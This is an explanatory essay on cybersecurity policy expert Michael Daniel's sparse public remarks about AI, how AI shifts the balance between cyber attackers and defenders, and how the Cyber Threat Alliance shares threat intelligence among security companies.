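# Michael Daniel on how AI changes cyberattack and cyberdefense

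## Who is Michael Daniel, and what has he said publicly about AI?

Michael Daniel is an American specialist in cybersecurity policy. He coordinated that policy in the White House under President Barack Obama from 2012 to 2017, then became head of the Cyber Threat Alliance (the Alliance), a nonprofit association of cybersecurity companies that share information about attackers. In interviews he talks mostly about cybercrime and how companies and governments could work together against it. He says very little about AI. Three long conversations from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together contain one remark about it, two sentences long. Working out how he expects AI to change attack and defense therefore means relying partly on his broader view of cybersecurity, which he has explained at length and much of which comes from his early career.

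### From budgets to cybersecurity

Daniel came to the subject through budget work. From 1995 to 2012, he worked at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that prepares the president's budget, where he oversaw funding for the intelligence agencies, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Michael Daniel*. He has degrees from Princeton, the Harvard Kennedy School (a school of public policy) and the National Defense University, according to the conference CyberNext Brussels.

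In *Cybercrime*, a 2023 episode of Microsoft executive Ann Johnson's podcast Afternoon Cyber Tea, Daniel recalled that the intelligence agencies asked for billions of dollars in the mid-2000s for something called cyber. Nobody in the White House really knew what the agencies were asking for, and the budget director told Daniel and one colleague to "go get smart on this cyber thing."

A briefing from around that time seems to have shaped his thinking more than the assignment did. Daniel described it in 2024 on Cyber Focus, a podcast from Auburn University's McCrary Institute. Staff from the National Security Agency and the CIA were explaining how intruders worked, and Daniel stopped one of them to ask whether the attackers were really getting in through a hole that the defenders knew about and had a fix for, but had not closed. The briefer said they pretty much were. Daniel remembers deciding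 on the spot that this was less a technical problem than one of economics and incentives.

The story is tidy, and Daniel told it some twenty years later, but he does think this way. Later in the same conversation, he explained insecure software similarly, saying that the market rewards whoever ships first, so companies that put security second are behaving rationally. His general views suggest that he would probably ask who has a reason to use AI well before asking how capable it is, but he did not apply the argument to AI in either interview.

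Daniel was cybersecurity coordinator on the National Security Council staff from June 2012 to January 2017, according to Dark Reading's *Michael Daniel*. The job combined writing national strategy with managing emergencies, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of federal personnel records that the government disclosed in 2015. In *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), an episode of Palo Alto Networks' podcast Threat Vector, he recalled that two weeks into an incident his colleagues would still be arguing over how many thousands of people it had affected, and that a reliable picture took a month or two. This gave him a good deal of sympathy for victims and little faith in early accounts.

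Daniel joined the Alliance in February 2017. He told Afternoon Cyber Tea that he took the job because information sharing is a hard problem with large benefits, and because he wanted to learn how to build a nonprofit from scratch. He still appears to lead it. The World Economic Forum's *Michael Daniel*, a profile page with a 2026 copyright notice, lists him as president and chief executive from "2017 to present." The page gives no month, so it supports the claim for 2026 but doesn't confirm it for December.

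Ann Johnson introduced Daniel in 2023 as co-chair of the US Joint Ransomware Task Force, which is probably wrong, though he didn't correct her. That task force is a government body, and Daniel had left government six years earlier. Lawfare instead connects him with the "private sector Ransomware Task Force," which fits the group convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. In the same interview with Johnson, Daniel mentioned working with the Institute on model rules for reporting cyber incidents. Johnson very likely confused the two task forces. It is less certain that Daniel was co-chair of the private group, since Lawfare lists no title for him there.

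### How an intrusion works

One invented example covers most of the vocabulary Daniel uses. An accounts clerk at a mid-sized manufacturer receives an email that seems to come from a supplier, with a link to a supposed invoice. The link opens a copy of the company's login page, and the clerk types in a password. An intruder uses it to log in as the clerk, looks around the network, and finds a server running out-of-date software. A flaw in that software lets the intruder take over an administrator's account. The intruder then copies the customer database and sends it to a rented server abroad.

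The flaw in the server's software is a vulnerability, a weakness in a program or its configuration that an attacker can use. New ones turn up constantly, and companies cannot fix them all at once. NIST, the US standards agency, had long helped companies decide which to fix first by adding detail to each entry in a public database. Daniel complained to the McCrary Institute in 2024 that NIST had largely stopped adding this detail that February and was struggling to find the resources to catch up.

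The kind of crime depends on what the intruder does next. In a ransomware attack, the criminal locks or steals the company's data and demands payment. Daniel told Afternoon Cyber Tea that criminals who once only encrypted data began threatening to publish it as well, and then to knock the victim's website offline if they weren't paid. Some sent harassing messages to executives and their spouses. In business email compromise, the criminal instead poses as someone the victim trusts. The intruder could write to the manufacturer's customers from the clerk's own account and ask them to pay the next invoice into a different bank account. In 2023, Daniel named ransomware and business email compromise as the two biggest threats to a medium-sized company almost anywhere, and said he was struck by how little the list changed.

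The intrusion also leaves traces, such as the address of the rented server and the digital fingerprint of any malicious file. Security specialists call these traces indicators of compromise, and other companies can search their own networks for them. Indicators are the most basic kind of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and their methods that helps others detect or stop them. Trinity Cyber, an Alliance member, contributes several thousand indicators a week, according to its vice president of threat analysis in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026).

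The manufacturer could have stopped this attack at several points. A second login check, such as a code on the clerk's phone, might have made the stolen password useless. Dividing the network into sealed-off parts might have kept the intruder from reaching the server, and encryption might have made the database unreadable to them. Daniel made this argument on Afternoon Cyber Tea as advice to exhausted defenders. He said they will always fail if they define success as keeping every intruder out, but they have several chances to keep intruders from getting what they came for.

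Specialists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy and cheap it is to attack successfully, compared with defending successfully. AI could shift this balance in either direction. It can write the supplier's email more convincingly and in any language, and it can find the flaw in the server faster, for the intruder or for the company that wants to repair it.

Criminals already use AI in schemes much like the invented one. In September 2026, Microsoft and a group of industry partners disrupted EvilTokens, a service that rented out tools for phishing, or tricking people with fake messages. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, reported that the service used AI throughout the attack. Its customers stole tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in, and used them to take over accounts and commit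 business email compromise.

Specialists disagree about how this affects the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2026, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, warned that attackers were using AI to move faster than modern defenses can handle (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*). Three weeks later, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quoted experts who think that long-used security controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger.

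### The interviews, from 2023 to 2026

Daniel's one clear remark on AI in these conversations dates from mid-July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Near the end of a long answer to a question about emerging threats from the host, Ann Johnson, he said that large language models and generative AI would bring threats of their own, as would the growing number of household and industrial devices on the internet. He added that every new technology does. The remark was a safe one, and it was brief partly because Johnson said they would come back to generative AI in a moment, but moved on to ransomware and never did.

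AI does not come up in Daniel's 2024 Cyber Focus interview. The host, Frank Cilluffo of the McCrary Institute, asked him about who should carry the burden of security, how to impose consequences on criminals, and who should pay for the nonprofits that keep parts of the internet running. This omission is more telling than the others because Cilluffo ended by asking what question had been missing, and Daniel could have raised any subject. He chose the lessons of the war in Ukraine and the hidden dependencies between critical companies, although generative AI had by then been a regular topic at security conferences for more than a year. AI was evidently not at the front of his mind, though that doesn't mean he thought it unimportant.

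The Threat Vector interview of July 2025 is easier to misread because Palo Alto Networks advertised the episode as covering "the impact of AI on defenses," yet AI never comes up in the transcript. Daniel's opening lines, insisting that society is not helpless against cyberattacks, do not recur later in the conversation. The editors evidently cut some of the interview, which may have included an exchange about AI.

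A month later, Palo Alto Networks published an article about the interview, *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* (2025). Its closing passage opens with a sentence about attackers using AI to speed up their work, followed directly by Daniel's words about not being helpless. The company wrote the sentence about AI, and Daniel's words in the transcript concern malicious activity in general, but a quick reader would take the quotation as his answer to AI.

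Congress came up in that interview only in connection with a 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information. The law was due to expire at the end of September 2025, and Daniel wanted it renewed. Daniel has also testified before congressional committees, but it is unclear from the interviews whether any of that testimony concerned AI.

On 16 September 2025 Daniel appeared on Code and Country, a podcast from the security company Plurilock. The summary in Plurilock's *Michael Daniel* (2025) covers early cyber budgets, the Sony and personnel-records incidents, the evolution of ransomware and how cybersecurity risk falls on the wrong people. It doesn't mention AI. AI is also not among the four topics listed in SecuritySenses' *Unexpected hurdles creating U.S. cyber policies*, an undated summary of another interview, possibly from 2026. Either summary could easily omit a passing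 remark. The closest topic in the SecuritySenses summary is a warning that the industry's accumulated "tech debt," meaning old software and postponed repairs, may be coming due. AI that finds flaws quickly would be one obvious reason, but the summary doesn't make that connection.

Two items from 2026 could be mistaken for new statements by Daniel. On 11 June, Palo Alto Networks reissued the Threat Vector conversation as *Encore* (2026), with the same line about AI in the description, so anything quoted from it dates from the previous summer. In September, the Alliance's blog published Brown's post, which treats frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as a reason to share more intelligence. Daniel may well agree with it, but Brown is an executive at a member company, and the Alliance labelled the post a guest blog.

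### Who pays, and who asks the questions

The Alliance's member companies, which sell security, also fund it. *Michael Daniel*, a profile published by the vendor Abnormal AI, names Cisco, Fortinet, McAfee and Palo Alto Networks among them. Daniel's interviewers also have ties to the security industry or to him. Michael Sikorski, who questioned him on Threat Vector, works for Palo Alto Networks and sits on the Alliance's board, as he told listeners at the start. Ann Johnson's employer, Microsoft, was a partner in the Cybercrime Atlas, a Daniel project to build a shared map of the criminal underworld. Daniel is a senior fellow at the institute that produces Cyber Focus. Plurilock sells security services.

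This affects what the interviews can show, though it doesn't make him wrong. Sikorski asked one hard question, about when the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, but did not press Daniel on his answer. Daniel said it is very rare for collaboration to have no place at any stage, then allowed exceptions for secret government operations, intellectual property and customers' data.

Daniel told Afternoon Cyber Tea that most businesses will never be good at exchanging technical threat data and should expect their security provider to do it for them. That is reasonable, since few manufacturers employ anyone who could read a list of several thousand indicators. But his interests are also plainest here, because this arrangement makes the Alliance's members indispensable.

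It is harder to tell how Daniel's position might affect his view of how serious the danger is. Security companies profit from alarm, but he mostly reassures, saying in both 2023 and 2025 that the situation is not hopeless. That message could also suit the companies, since customers who believe defense is hopeless have no reason to buy it. Daniel told Palo Alto Networks that governments cannot be direct members of the Alliance, so that nobody would think it was doing a government's bidding. The Alliance does not have the same independence from the companies that belong to it.

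## Does he think AI favors attackers or defenders?

Daniel has not said which side he expects AI to favor. He came closest when he said, probably in 2024, that criminals had been slow to adopt generative AI and that it had not fundamentally changed cybersecurity. He has also long argued that defenders can succeed if they stop judging themselves by whether anyone gets in. Together, these views suggest that he expects AI to help attackers somewhat, but not decisively. This interpretation is based on statements from 2023 to 2025, before AI became much better at finding software flaws in 2026. His account of cybercrime fits the evidence from 2026 well, but his confidence in layered defenses is harder to judge.

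### Statements on AI, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Daniel said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that generative AI would bring threats, as every new technology does. But most of his answer was about how little changes. He said criminals vary their techniques but keep committing the same basic crimes.

He was more direct in the abstract of a conference talk, *Adversarial Use of GenAI*. Speculation about how attackers might use generative AI had "run rampant," he wrote, but malicious actors had adopted the tools more slowly than expected, and the tools had not fundamentally altered the cybersecurity landscape. Daniel probably wrote the undated abstract in 2024, because it calls an Alliance report on the subject a draft, and the Alliance published that report on 14 January 2025, according to Health-ISAC (2025), a health-sector group that helped with it. He also promised to discuss in the talk what might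 change in the near term, but the abstract doesn't include those predictions, which would be more useful now than the findings.

The Alliance's analysts concluded that generative AI had helped attackers produce phishing campaigns, investment scams and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) faster. It had not made attackers smarter, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious actors’ GenAI use has yet to match the hype*. AI could help them write malware, for example, but a person still had to adjust the result. Daniel chose to present these findings, so he presumably agreed with the main ones.

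The evidence came from the Alliance's members, who could easily have missed a good deal of attackers' AI use. A well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Attackers may therefore have been adopting AI faster than it appeared.

Daniel came close to the subject again in October 2025, at a World Economic Forum event in Dubai. In *'We're continuously under attack'*, an article about AI and quantum computing, Reynolds (2025) quoted him as saying that society will have to develop ways to "cope with those technologies." But all his examples were about quantum computing. He said it threatens encryption, that specialists are already developing encryption to resist it, and that it will also help secure communications. He might well say something similar about AI, that it is a threat with countermeasures and some benefits, but he didn't say so in that article.

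There is little sign that his view changed over these two years. In 2023 he made a general prediction, he reported in the abstract that the evidence so far was undramatic, and in Dubai he spoke about coping. The transcript of the July 2025 Threat Vector interview has no passage on AI, so it can't show whether his view had changed. With so few statements, a real shift would be easy to miss.

### Cybercrime as a business

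Daniel usually explains cybercrime by how well it pays. In 2023 he said that more criminal groups and more governments were getting involved because it is easy to start, the return is high and the risk is often minimal. He told the McCrary Institute in 2024 that cybercrime had gone from something like a craft to an industry. Some groups only break into companies and sell the access, others build ransomware and license it to whoever carries out the attack, and others turn the cryptocurrency proceeds into ordinary money. Citing a think-tank study from memory, he also said the chance of arrest and prosecution was below half a percent for a cybercrime, compared with about 50% for physical crimes.

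Daniel said in 2023 that criminal groups have the money and tools to be sophisticated when they need to be, but "they don't often need to be, unfortunately." This would help explain the slow adoption of AI he described later, because a criminal whose ordinary phishing emails already work has little reason to spend months experimenting with a new tool.

AI can still make the ordinary work faster. A criminal who wants the accounts clerk at the invented manufacturer to pay a false invoice first has to find out who supplies the company and who approves its payments. Language models do this kind of searching and summarizing well, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains in such research in the last quarter of 2025. A model can then write the email in fluent English, or any other language, and imitate the supplier's tone. If the clerk hesitates,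 the criminal can call using a copy of the supplier's voice. Each attempt now takes less time, so the criminal can try more companies.

Daniel himself has set out only the economics. The Alliance's analysts described the convincing emails, the cloned voices and the lower barriers to entry. The evidence on target research comes from Google and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose assessment Brown cites. The claim that one criminal can make more attempts is mostly an inference from the lower cost. It does fit *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026), which reports that both state-linked and criminal hackers are using automation and AI agents to find new victims.

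The inference is worth taking seriously because cheaper attempts also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose a tailored fraud brings in $50,000 when it works, and works once in a thousand tries, so each try earns $50 on average. If each try takes $100 of a criminal's time, the fraud loses money, but if AI cuts that cost to $10, it becomes profitable without being any more convincing. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could expand crime considerably without creating a new kind of it. Small companies would probably be affected most, since many have been safe only because they weren't worth the effort.

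AI changes the other parts of Daniel's account less. Criminals still need someone to launder the money, and their risk of arrest was already so low that AI could hardly reduce it further.

The Alliance's advice on impersonation also suits this kind of crime. Its analysts recommended confirming a request through a second channel, requiring two people to approve a payment, or agreeing on a phrase in advance. A clerk who calls the supplier back on a known number doesn't need to work out whether the first voice was real, so the check can work even against a perfect imitation.

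### Several chances to stop an intruder

Daniel also defines success this way. He counts it as a win if an intruder gets in but achieves nothing, and he rejects the "castle and moat" idea of keeping every intruder out.

Another example with invented numbers, since Daniel gives none, shows how much this helps and how AI could undo it. Suppose the manufacturer has four barriers: a second login check, a divided network, a monitor that blocks large data transfers, and encryption. Each lets through half of the intruders who reach it. If the barriers work independently, about 6% of intruders get past all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Now suppose AI helps intruders enough that each barrier lets through 70%. About 24% then get past all four, almost four times as many, even though each barrier still stops 30% of the intruders who reach it.

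The arithmetic alone doesn't favor either side, because defenders can benefit from the same multiplication. If they use AI to make each barrier let through 35% of intruders instead of 50%, only about 1.5% get through all four.

It depends heavily on the barriers being independent, and real ones often aren't. In the invented intrusion, a flaw in one server gave the intruder an administrator's account. That account might also open the other parts of the network, switch off the monitor and decrypt the data. Suppose one intruder in five gets such an account and passes everything, while each barrier lets through 37.5% of the others. Each barrier, tested alone, still lets through half of all intruders, but about 22% now get past all four, instead of 6%. If AI doubled the share of intruders with such an account, to two in five, about 41% would get through.

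A company that tests its defenses one at a time could think it is much safer than it is. Daniel's advice to have several chances to stop an intruder still holds, but mainly if the barriers fail for different reasons. AI that helps intruders take over powerful accounts would do more damage than AI that makes them slightly better at everything.

The number of attempts also matters. With four independent barriers and a 6% success rate, a company that faces ten intruders in a year has about a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. With thirty intruders, the chance is about 86%. Attacks that are easy to attempt are therefore a problem even for a company whose defenses AI hasn't weakened.

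Another difficulty is that attackers can change their goals, as Daniel said happened with ransomware. Many organizations had invested in better protection against the first wave of attacks, which only encrypted data, and he thought the share of victims paying had begun to fall. He saw this as one reason criminals added threats to publish the data. A company protected against encryption could still be vulnerable to those threats.

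None of this makes his definition a bad one, because keeping every intruder out is impossible and he never promised that the alternative would end cybercrime. He hopes to reduce it to a level that societies can manage. Defenders can use his definition to see where to look for an advantage, but it doesn't establish whether they will still have one after attackers get better tools.

### Why others are more worried

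Daniel was judging what criminals were doing with AI. The more alarming assessments of 2026 rely largely on what AI models had become able to do, which changed very quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, traces the change through the previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI models discovered. A model first found one in 2024. Through most of 2025, reported discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. Then Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found over 500.

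On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The model found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It also combined several vulnerabilities into a single attack. The operating system flaws matter to the barrier example because an intruder who exploits one may get around several protections that run on top of the system. Mythos is also a clear advance on the malware help that the Alliance's analysts had described about fifteen months earlier, which still needed a person to finish the work.

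In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies from several countries warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). More than 100 signatories of an open letter said that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare and that hospitals and technology companies could soon be at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*). Some of those behind the letter build such models, so they know a great deal about the danger but also sell products that defend against it.

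Jones reported Unit 42's August warning that attackers were outpacing modern defenses. This warning is different because it concerns what attackers were already doing. It conflicts with the reassuring tone of Daniel's 2024 abstract, though not necessarily with what he thought by August 2026. His definition of success also doesn't account well for speed. A divided network stops some intruders outright, but it often works by slowing them until somebody notices. That delay may be worth very little if an intruder needs minutes instead of days.

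Steve Wallin of IBM stresses speed without reaching a gloomy conclusion. He told Townsend (2026), in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, that faster and larger attacks make resilience and recovery more urgent. His view is close to Daniel's, since both assume that some intruders will get in.

The disagreement depends largely on whether Daniel is right that criminals seldom need to be sophisticated. If he is, a model like Mythos may matter less to ordinary crime than its abilities suggest, because a stolen password is still easier to use than an unknown flaw in a browser. But he was describing a time when sophistication was expensive. Once a cheap model can supply it, criminals may use it even when simpler methods would work. Companies that have fixed their easy weaknesses would then lose much of their advantage over those that haven't.

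### Attacks and flaws in 2026

Much of the evidence on attacks in 2026 supports Daniel's emphasis on continuity, because it shows attackers using AI for activities that existed long before generative AI. The EvilTokens service that Kapko described used AI to help its customers commit business email compromise, which Daniel had named three years earlier as one of the two main threats. The UK National Cyber Security Centre assessment that Brown cited in September lists reconnaissance, social engineering and malware generation among the activities that attackers are using AI to enhance.

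This roughly fits Daniel's account, in which criminals use AI to do familiar things more cheaply. It doesn't settle whether he is still right that AI has not fundamentally altered the landscape. A large enough rise in ordinary attacks would be a serious change for defenders, even if none of the attacks were new. According to Help Net Security's summary, the Alliance's report called basic precautions such as software updates and offline backups essential even against attacks that use AI, but these precautions protect only the companies that take them.

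Anthropic's *attack navigator* reports that all 13,873 malicious actions the company observed in the misuse of its models fit into an existing catalogue of attack methods. A broad enough catalogue can fit almost anything, so this is weaker evidence that attack methods have stayed the same than it seems. Anthropic also said the catalogue had no entries for the behavior that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers and determines how quickly and widely they operate.

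Google's findings are harder to reconcile with the Alliance's conclusion that AI had created no entirely new threats. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun using, in real operations, a new kind of malware that uses AI to change its behavior while it runs. But three months later, the group again emphasized productivity gains and described some of its findings as early indicators and proofs of concept. It is not yet clear that the new malware matters much outside a few operations.

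The surge in vulnerabilities found by AI is hard to count as evidence for or against Daniel's view, because attackers exploit only some known flaws. Even if that share stayed at, say, one in a hundred, attackers would exploit twice as many flaws if AI doubled the number known.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers for finding flaws, but they also have to fix what they find. In the briefing Daniel remembers from the mid-2000s, the intruders were using flaws that defenders already knew how to fix. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but somebody still has to write each fix, and every company that uses the software then has to install it.

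## How does he think threat intelligence should be shared, and what does AI change?

Daniel wants security companies to exchange technical threat data and build it into products their customers already use, so that ordinary businesses don't have to exchange it themselves. The Alliance works this way, and its members must contribute data to receive any. Daniel doesn't connect AI with sharing in the interviews where he explains this model. Evidence from other people suggests that AI will make the simplest shared data go out of date sooner, and make early warnings and descriptions of attackers' behavior more valuable. The leading AI developers share threat information through a separate body, and none of them belongs to the Alliance.

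### Why security companies should do the sharing

After its intrusion, the invented manufacturer could warn other companies about the rented server that received its data. Daniel said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that he thinks most companies could never do this well "at speed, at scale." He told Palo Alto Networks in 2025 that an analyst can easily send a friend at another company a spreadsheet once. Doing it regularly for years takes common standards, technical infrastructure and somebody's time, and sharing is usually the fifth or sixth priority of whoever is responsible for it. He considers the technical problems small next to the legal and cultural ones, which include some legitimate worries, such as exposing a customer.

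Daniel jokes that the Alliance is the "anti-Field of Dreams." In the film, a farmer builds a baseball field and the players come, but companies don't start sharing threat intelligence just because an exchange exists. The FBI seems to have a similar problem. Starks (2026) reported in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* that the head of the bureau's cyber division thinks companies misunderstand what the bureau does with their data.

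Security companies have the staff to share threat intelligence, but doing so also helps their competitors. Daniel responds that almost nobody makes money by selling indicators. He says customers choose a security company for its technology, its service and its knowledge of their industry, and that more data improves all of these. In SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, an undated interview from when the Alliance had 26 members, he said that no company sees everything, so "My inadequate pool of data is better than hers" is a poor sales pitch.

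This argument probably fits large companies best. When Daniel made it on Threat Vector, Sikorski replied that a few companies might sell indicators, though none as big as the Alliance's members. A small company whose main asset is unusual data gives up more by sharing than one that sells firewalls to thousands of customers. Still, direct competitors Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec agreed to try sharing in 2014, starting with a handshake agreement, according to Whitbey (2026) in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*.

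### How the exchange works

*Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026) lists 39 member companies as of 17 November 2026 and quotes Daniel as the Alliance's president and chief executive. The fullest description of how members share threat intelligence is *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*, by Neil Jenkins, then the Alliance's chief analytic officer. Jenkins wrote it several years ago, so some details may have changed.

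When a member finds a new malicious file, it records the file's fingerprint in STIX, a standard format that other companies' software can read. The Alliance encourages members to add context, such as which techniques the attacker used from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, but discourages them from including information about victims.

An algorithm then scores the submission, giving more credit for prompt reporting and useful context. The platform also tags it with the member's name, so a careless company damages its own reputation. Members that have contributed enough can build the shared data into their products. Jenkins wrote that the resulting protections reached customers worldwide within minutes.

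The required minimum is meant to stop free riding. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) says that in earlier sharing groups, large companies supplied most of the intelligence and smaller ones took more than they gave, which could cause resentment. The minimum was originally daily, The Hans India (2017) reported, but Daniel later described weekly submissions that the Alliance grades. Companies can't pay instead of contributing, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* (2023).

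Daniel told SC Media that the Alliance could expel a freeloader but had never had to. It had also never rejected an applicant for failing to meet its criteria. This may mean that the rules are working well or that the minimum is fairly easy to meet.

The published volume figures are old. Jenkins gave a total of more than 3.5 million indicators a month. The Paypers' *NEC joins Cyber Threat Alliance for sharing cyber threat information*, written when the alliance had 20 members, put the flow at about 65,000 STIX packages a day. One package can hold several pieces of information, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Membership has nearly doubled since the earlier figure.

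The Early Share program relies on people more than on automation. A member sends the others a draft of its research, usually 24 to 72 hours before publication, and they keep it private while they check whether their products would stop the attack. The program began in May 2018, and members had shared more than 215 reports and blog posts through it when Jenkins wrote. Sikorski said on Threat Vector that other attackers often start copying a technique 48 to 72 hours after someone publishes it, so a few days' notice can be enough for members to add protections before the copying starts.

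All this requires competitors to trust each other. Daniel said every meeting opens with an antitrust statement that rules out any talk of products, prices or future plans. Members have also agreed not to use newly disclosed flaws in competitors' products to win sales. AI will probably strain that agreement more, because it finds flaws in security products too.

### WannaCry

Daniel's main example of successful sharing is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017 by copying itself from computer to computer. At first, security companies assumed that it arrived by email and that they hadn't found the email yet. The Alliance, which then had 14 members, got many of them on a call to compare what they were seeing. None had found an email, so they started looking elsewhere. WannaCry was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had recently fixed. Daniel told SC Media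 that the Alliance's work probably cut 24 to 72 hours off the response.

To see why the call helped, suppose WannaCry had spread by email and each company had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of having caught one of the emails by then. A single company would still have had a 70% chance of finding none, so its failure to find one meant little. But if the companies' chances were independent, the chance of all 14 finding none would have been less than 1% (0.7^14).

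The example is better evidence for conversations between analysts than for the automated exchange, because nobody could have submitted an indicator for an email that didn't exist. Daniel also didn't explain how he estimated the time saved.

Companies that had installed Microsoft's fix were already safe from this way of spreading, even without shared intelligence. Jeannette Jarvis, the Alliance's chief business officer, made a similar point about attacks in general in *Don't Make It Easy for Them* (October 2026). She wrote that AI is helping attackers operate at a larger scale, but that most successful attacks still depend on weaknesses that defenders have neglected.

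### What AI changes

AI threatens file fingerprints most directly. A fingerprint identifies one exact file, and changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint. Before generative AI, attackers were already altering their files to avoid detection, but AI could make this easier and more thorough. Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI to alter themselves and hide. If every infected computer received its own version, a fingerprint from one victim would never match the file on another victim's computer.

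Descriptions of behavior should last longer, because an intruder with a new file still has to get a password, move through the network and copy the data out. The Alliance was partly prepared for this. Its 2017 platform already gathered everything about an attack campaign into "Adversary Playbooks," and its 2025 report on generative AI recommended tools that look for suspicious behavior, according to Help Net Security.

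But the malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group described can also change its behavior while it runs, so defenders can't always rely on behavior to identify it either. Some of this malware has to contact an AI model for new instructions, and defenders could look for that contact. Malware that carried a small model with it wouldn't need to make that contact.

AI also helps defenders make sense of what they receive. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris Meserole (2026) said AI agents can sort through large numbers of alerts, pick out the most serious and quickly write rules for detecting new attacks. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the leading AI developers. Its members sell such agents, but the claim is plausible, since much of the work is reading and comparing large amounts of data.

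If an AI agent can read thousands of indicators for the manufacturer, the manufacturer might be able to take part in sharing after all, which could weaken Daniel's central argument. His conclusion probably still holds, because a better tool doesn't remove the obstacles he considers most important, legal worries and a lack of priority. The manufacturer would also still see attacks only on its own network, while a security company sees attacks on thousands of customers.

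People still have to judge the evidence. Brown, the Trinity Cyber executive who wrote the Alliance's September 2026 guest post, argued that faster sharing makes this judgment more important. If a member mistakenly reports a harmless server as malicious, and others load the report into their products automatically, customers around the world could lose access to that server within minutes. AMTSO, an industry association that runs a similar exchange, says about 90% of the samples its contributors submit prove to be malicious, so as many as one in ten could mislead recipients.

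AI could also make the Alliance's scoring easier to game. The algorithm gives points for context, and members could use a language model to write plausible context for a worthless indicator with almost no effort.

### How much the shared data is worth

Researchers who have compared commercial threat feeds have found little overlap between them. This supports Daniel's claim that no company sees everything, but it also suggests that each company misses a great deal. Suppose two feeds each contain 10,000 indicators and have only 300, or 3%, in common. If both were random samples of all malicious activity, each would cover about 3% of it, and the two together about 6%. Thirty-nine such feeds would cover about 70%, a large improvement, but would still miss about 30%.

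But real feeds aren't random samples. Feeds from a company that protects banks and one that protects factories may overlap very little, even if each covers its own area well. Low overlap is therefore a good reason to combine feeds, but it doesn't reliably show how much the combined data misses.

Sources also disagree about the same indicators. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence Accuracy Completeness Relevance and Freshness* describes a test of 600 indicators in February 2025. The researchers' combined verdict agreed with one well-known service 87.4% of the time and with another 39.6%. A company could therefore block or allow the same server depending on which service it used.

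Another common complaint is that shared data arrives late or without context. The Alliance's scoring and the Early Share program try to address this. *Building resilience through collaboration* reports that the Alliance's style guide for STIX submissions reduced data errors on its exchange platform. These measures are sensible, but neither cleaner data nor millions of indicators a month necessarily stops more attacks. Better evidence would be how often a shared indicator blocked an attack that the recipient would otherwise have missed.

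Daniel's model is hardest to apply to small organizations. A local bank can't join the Alliance, but it can benefit by buying security from a member. DefenseStorm, which serves only banks and credit unions, joined in September 2026. Its security chief promised to pass the Alliance's intelligence on to those customers, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes DefenseStorm as Newest Member*.

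That doesn't help an organization that can't afford a provider. US state and local governments have their own sharing body, the MS-ISAC, but it began charging fees in June 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *The Evolving Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Cyber Threat Landscape*. Daniel's model may therefore be weakest for small water, energy, healthcare and local government operators, which Meserole singled out as especially exposed when AI makes attacks easier.

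### Sharing among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None is on the Alliance's November 2026 list. Daniel told Palo Alto Networks that the Alliance is also meant for the security arms of platform providers, so at least Amazon, Google and Microsoft seem eligible.

All six members have signed the Forum's voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Meserole wants such channels to focus on "signal rather than volume." The Alliance instead shares large quantities of routine data and requires every member to contribute. Meserole's testimony mentions no minimum contribution or scoring. A company that never shares may be easy to notice among only six members, but Daniel's warning that people don't share just because a system exists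 applies to the Forum too.

AI developers and security companies also see different parts of an attack. A developer may notice a customer asking its model to help write ransomware, while a security company sees the ransomware when it reaches a victim. Connecting these observations could warn defenders earlier. Programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing bring developers and security specialists together, but mainly to find and fix flaws.

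Even a close connection would miss some attacks. Meserole warned that criminals can use openly released models without worrying about a developer's safeguards. When they run such a model on their own computers, its developer can't see how they use it, and the first evidence of an attack may be what a security company finds on the victim's network.

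## What does he want governments and companies to do?

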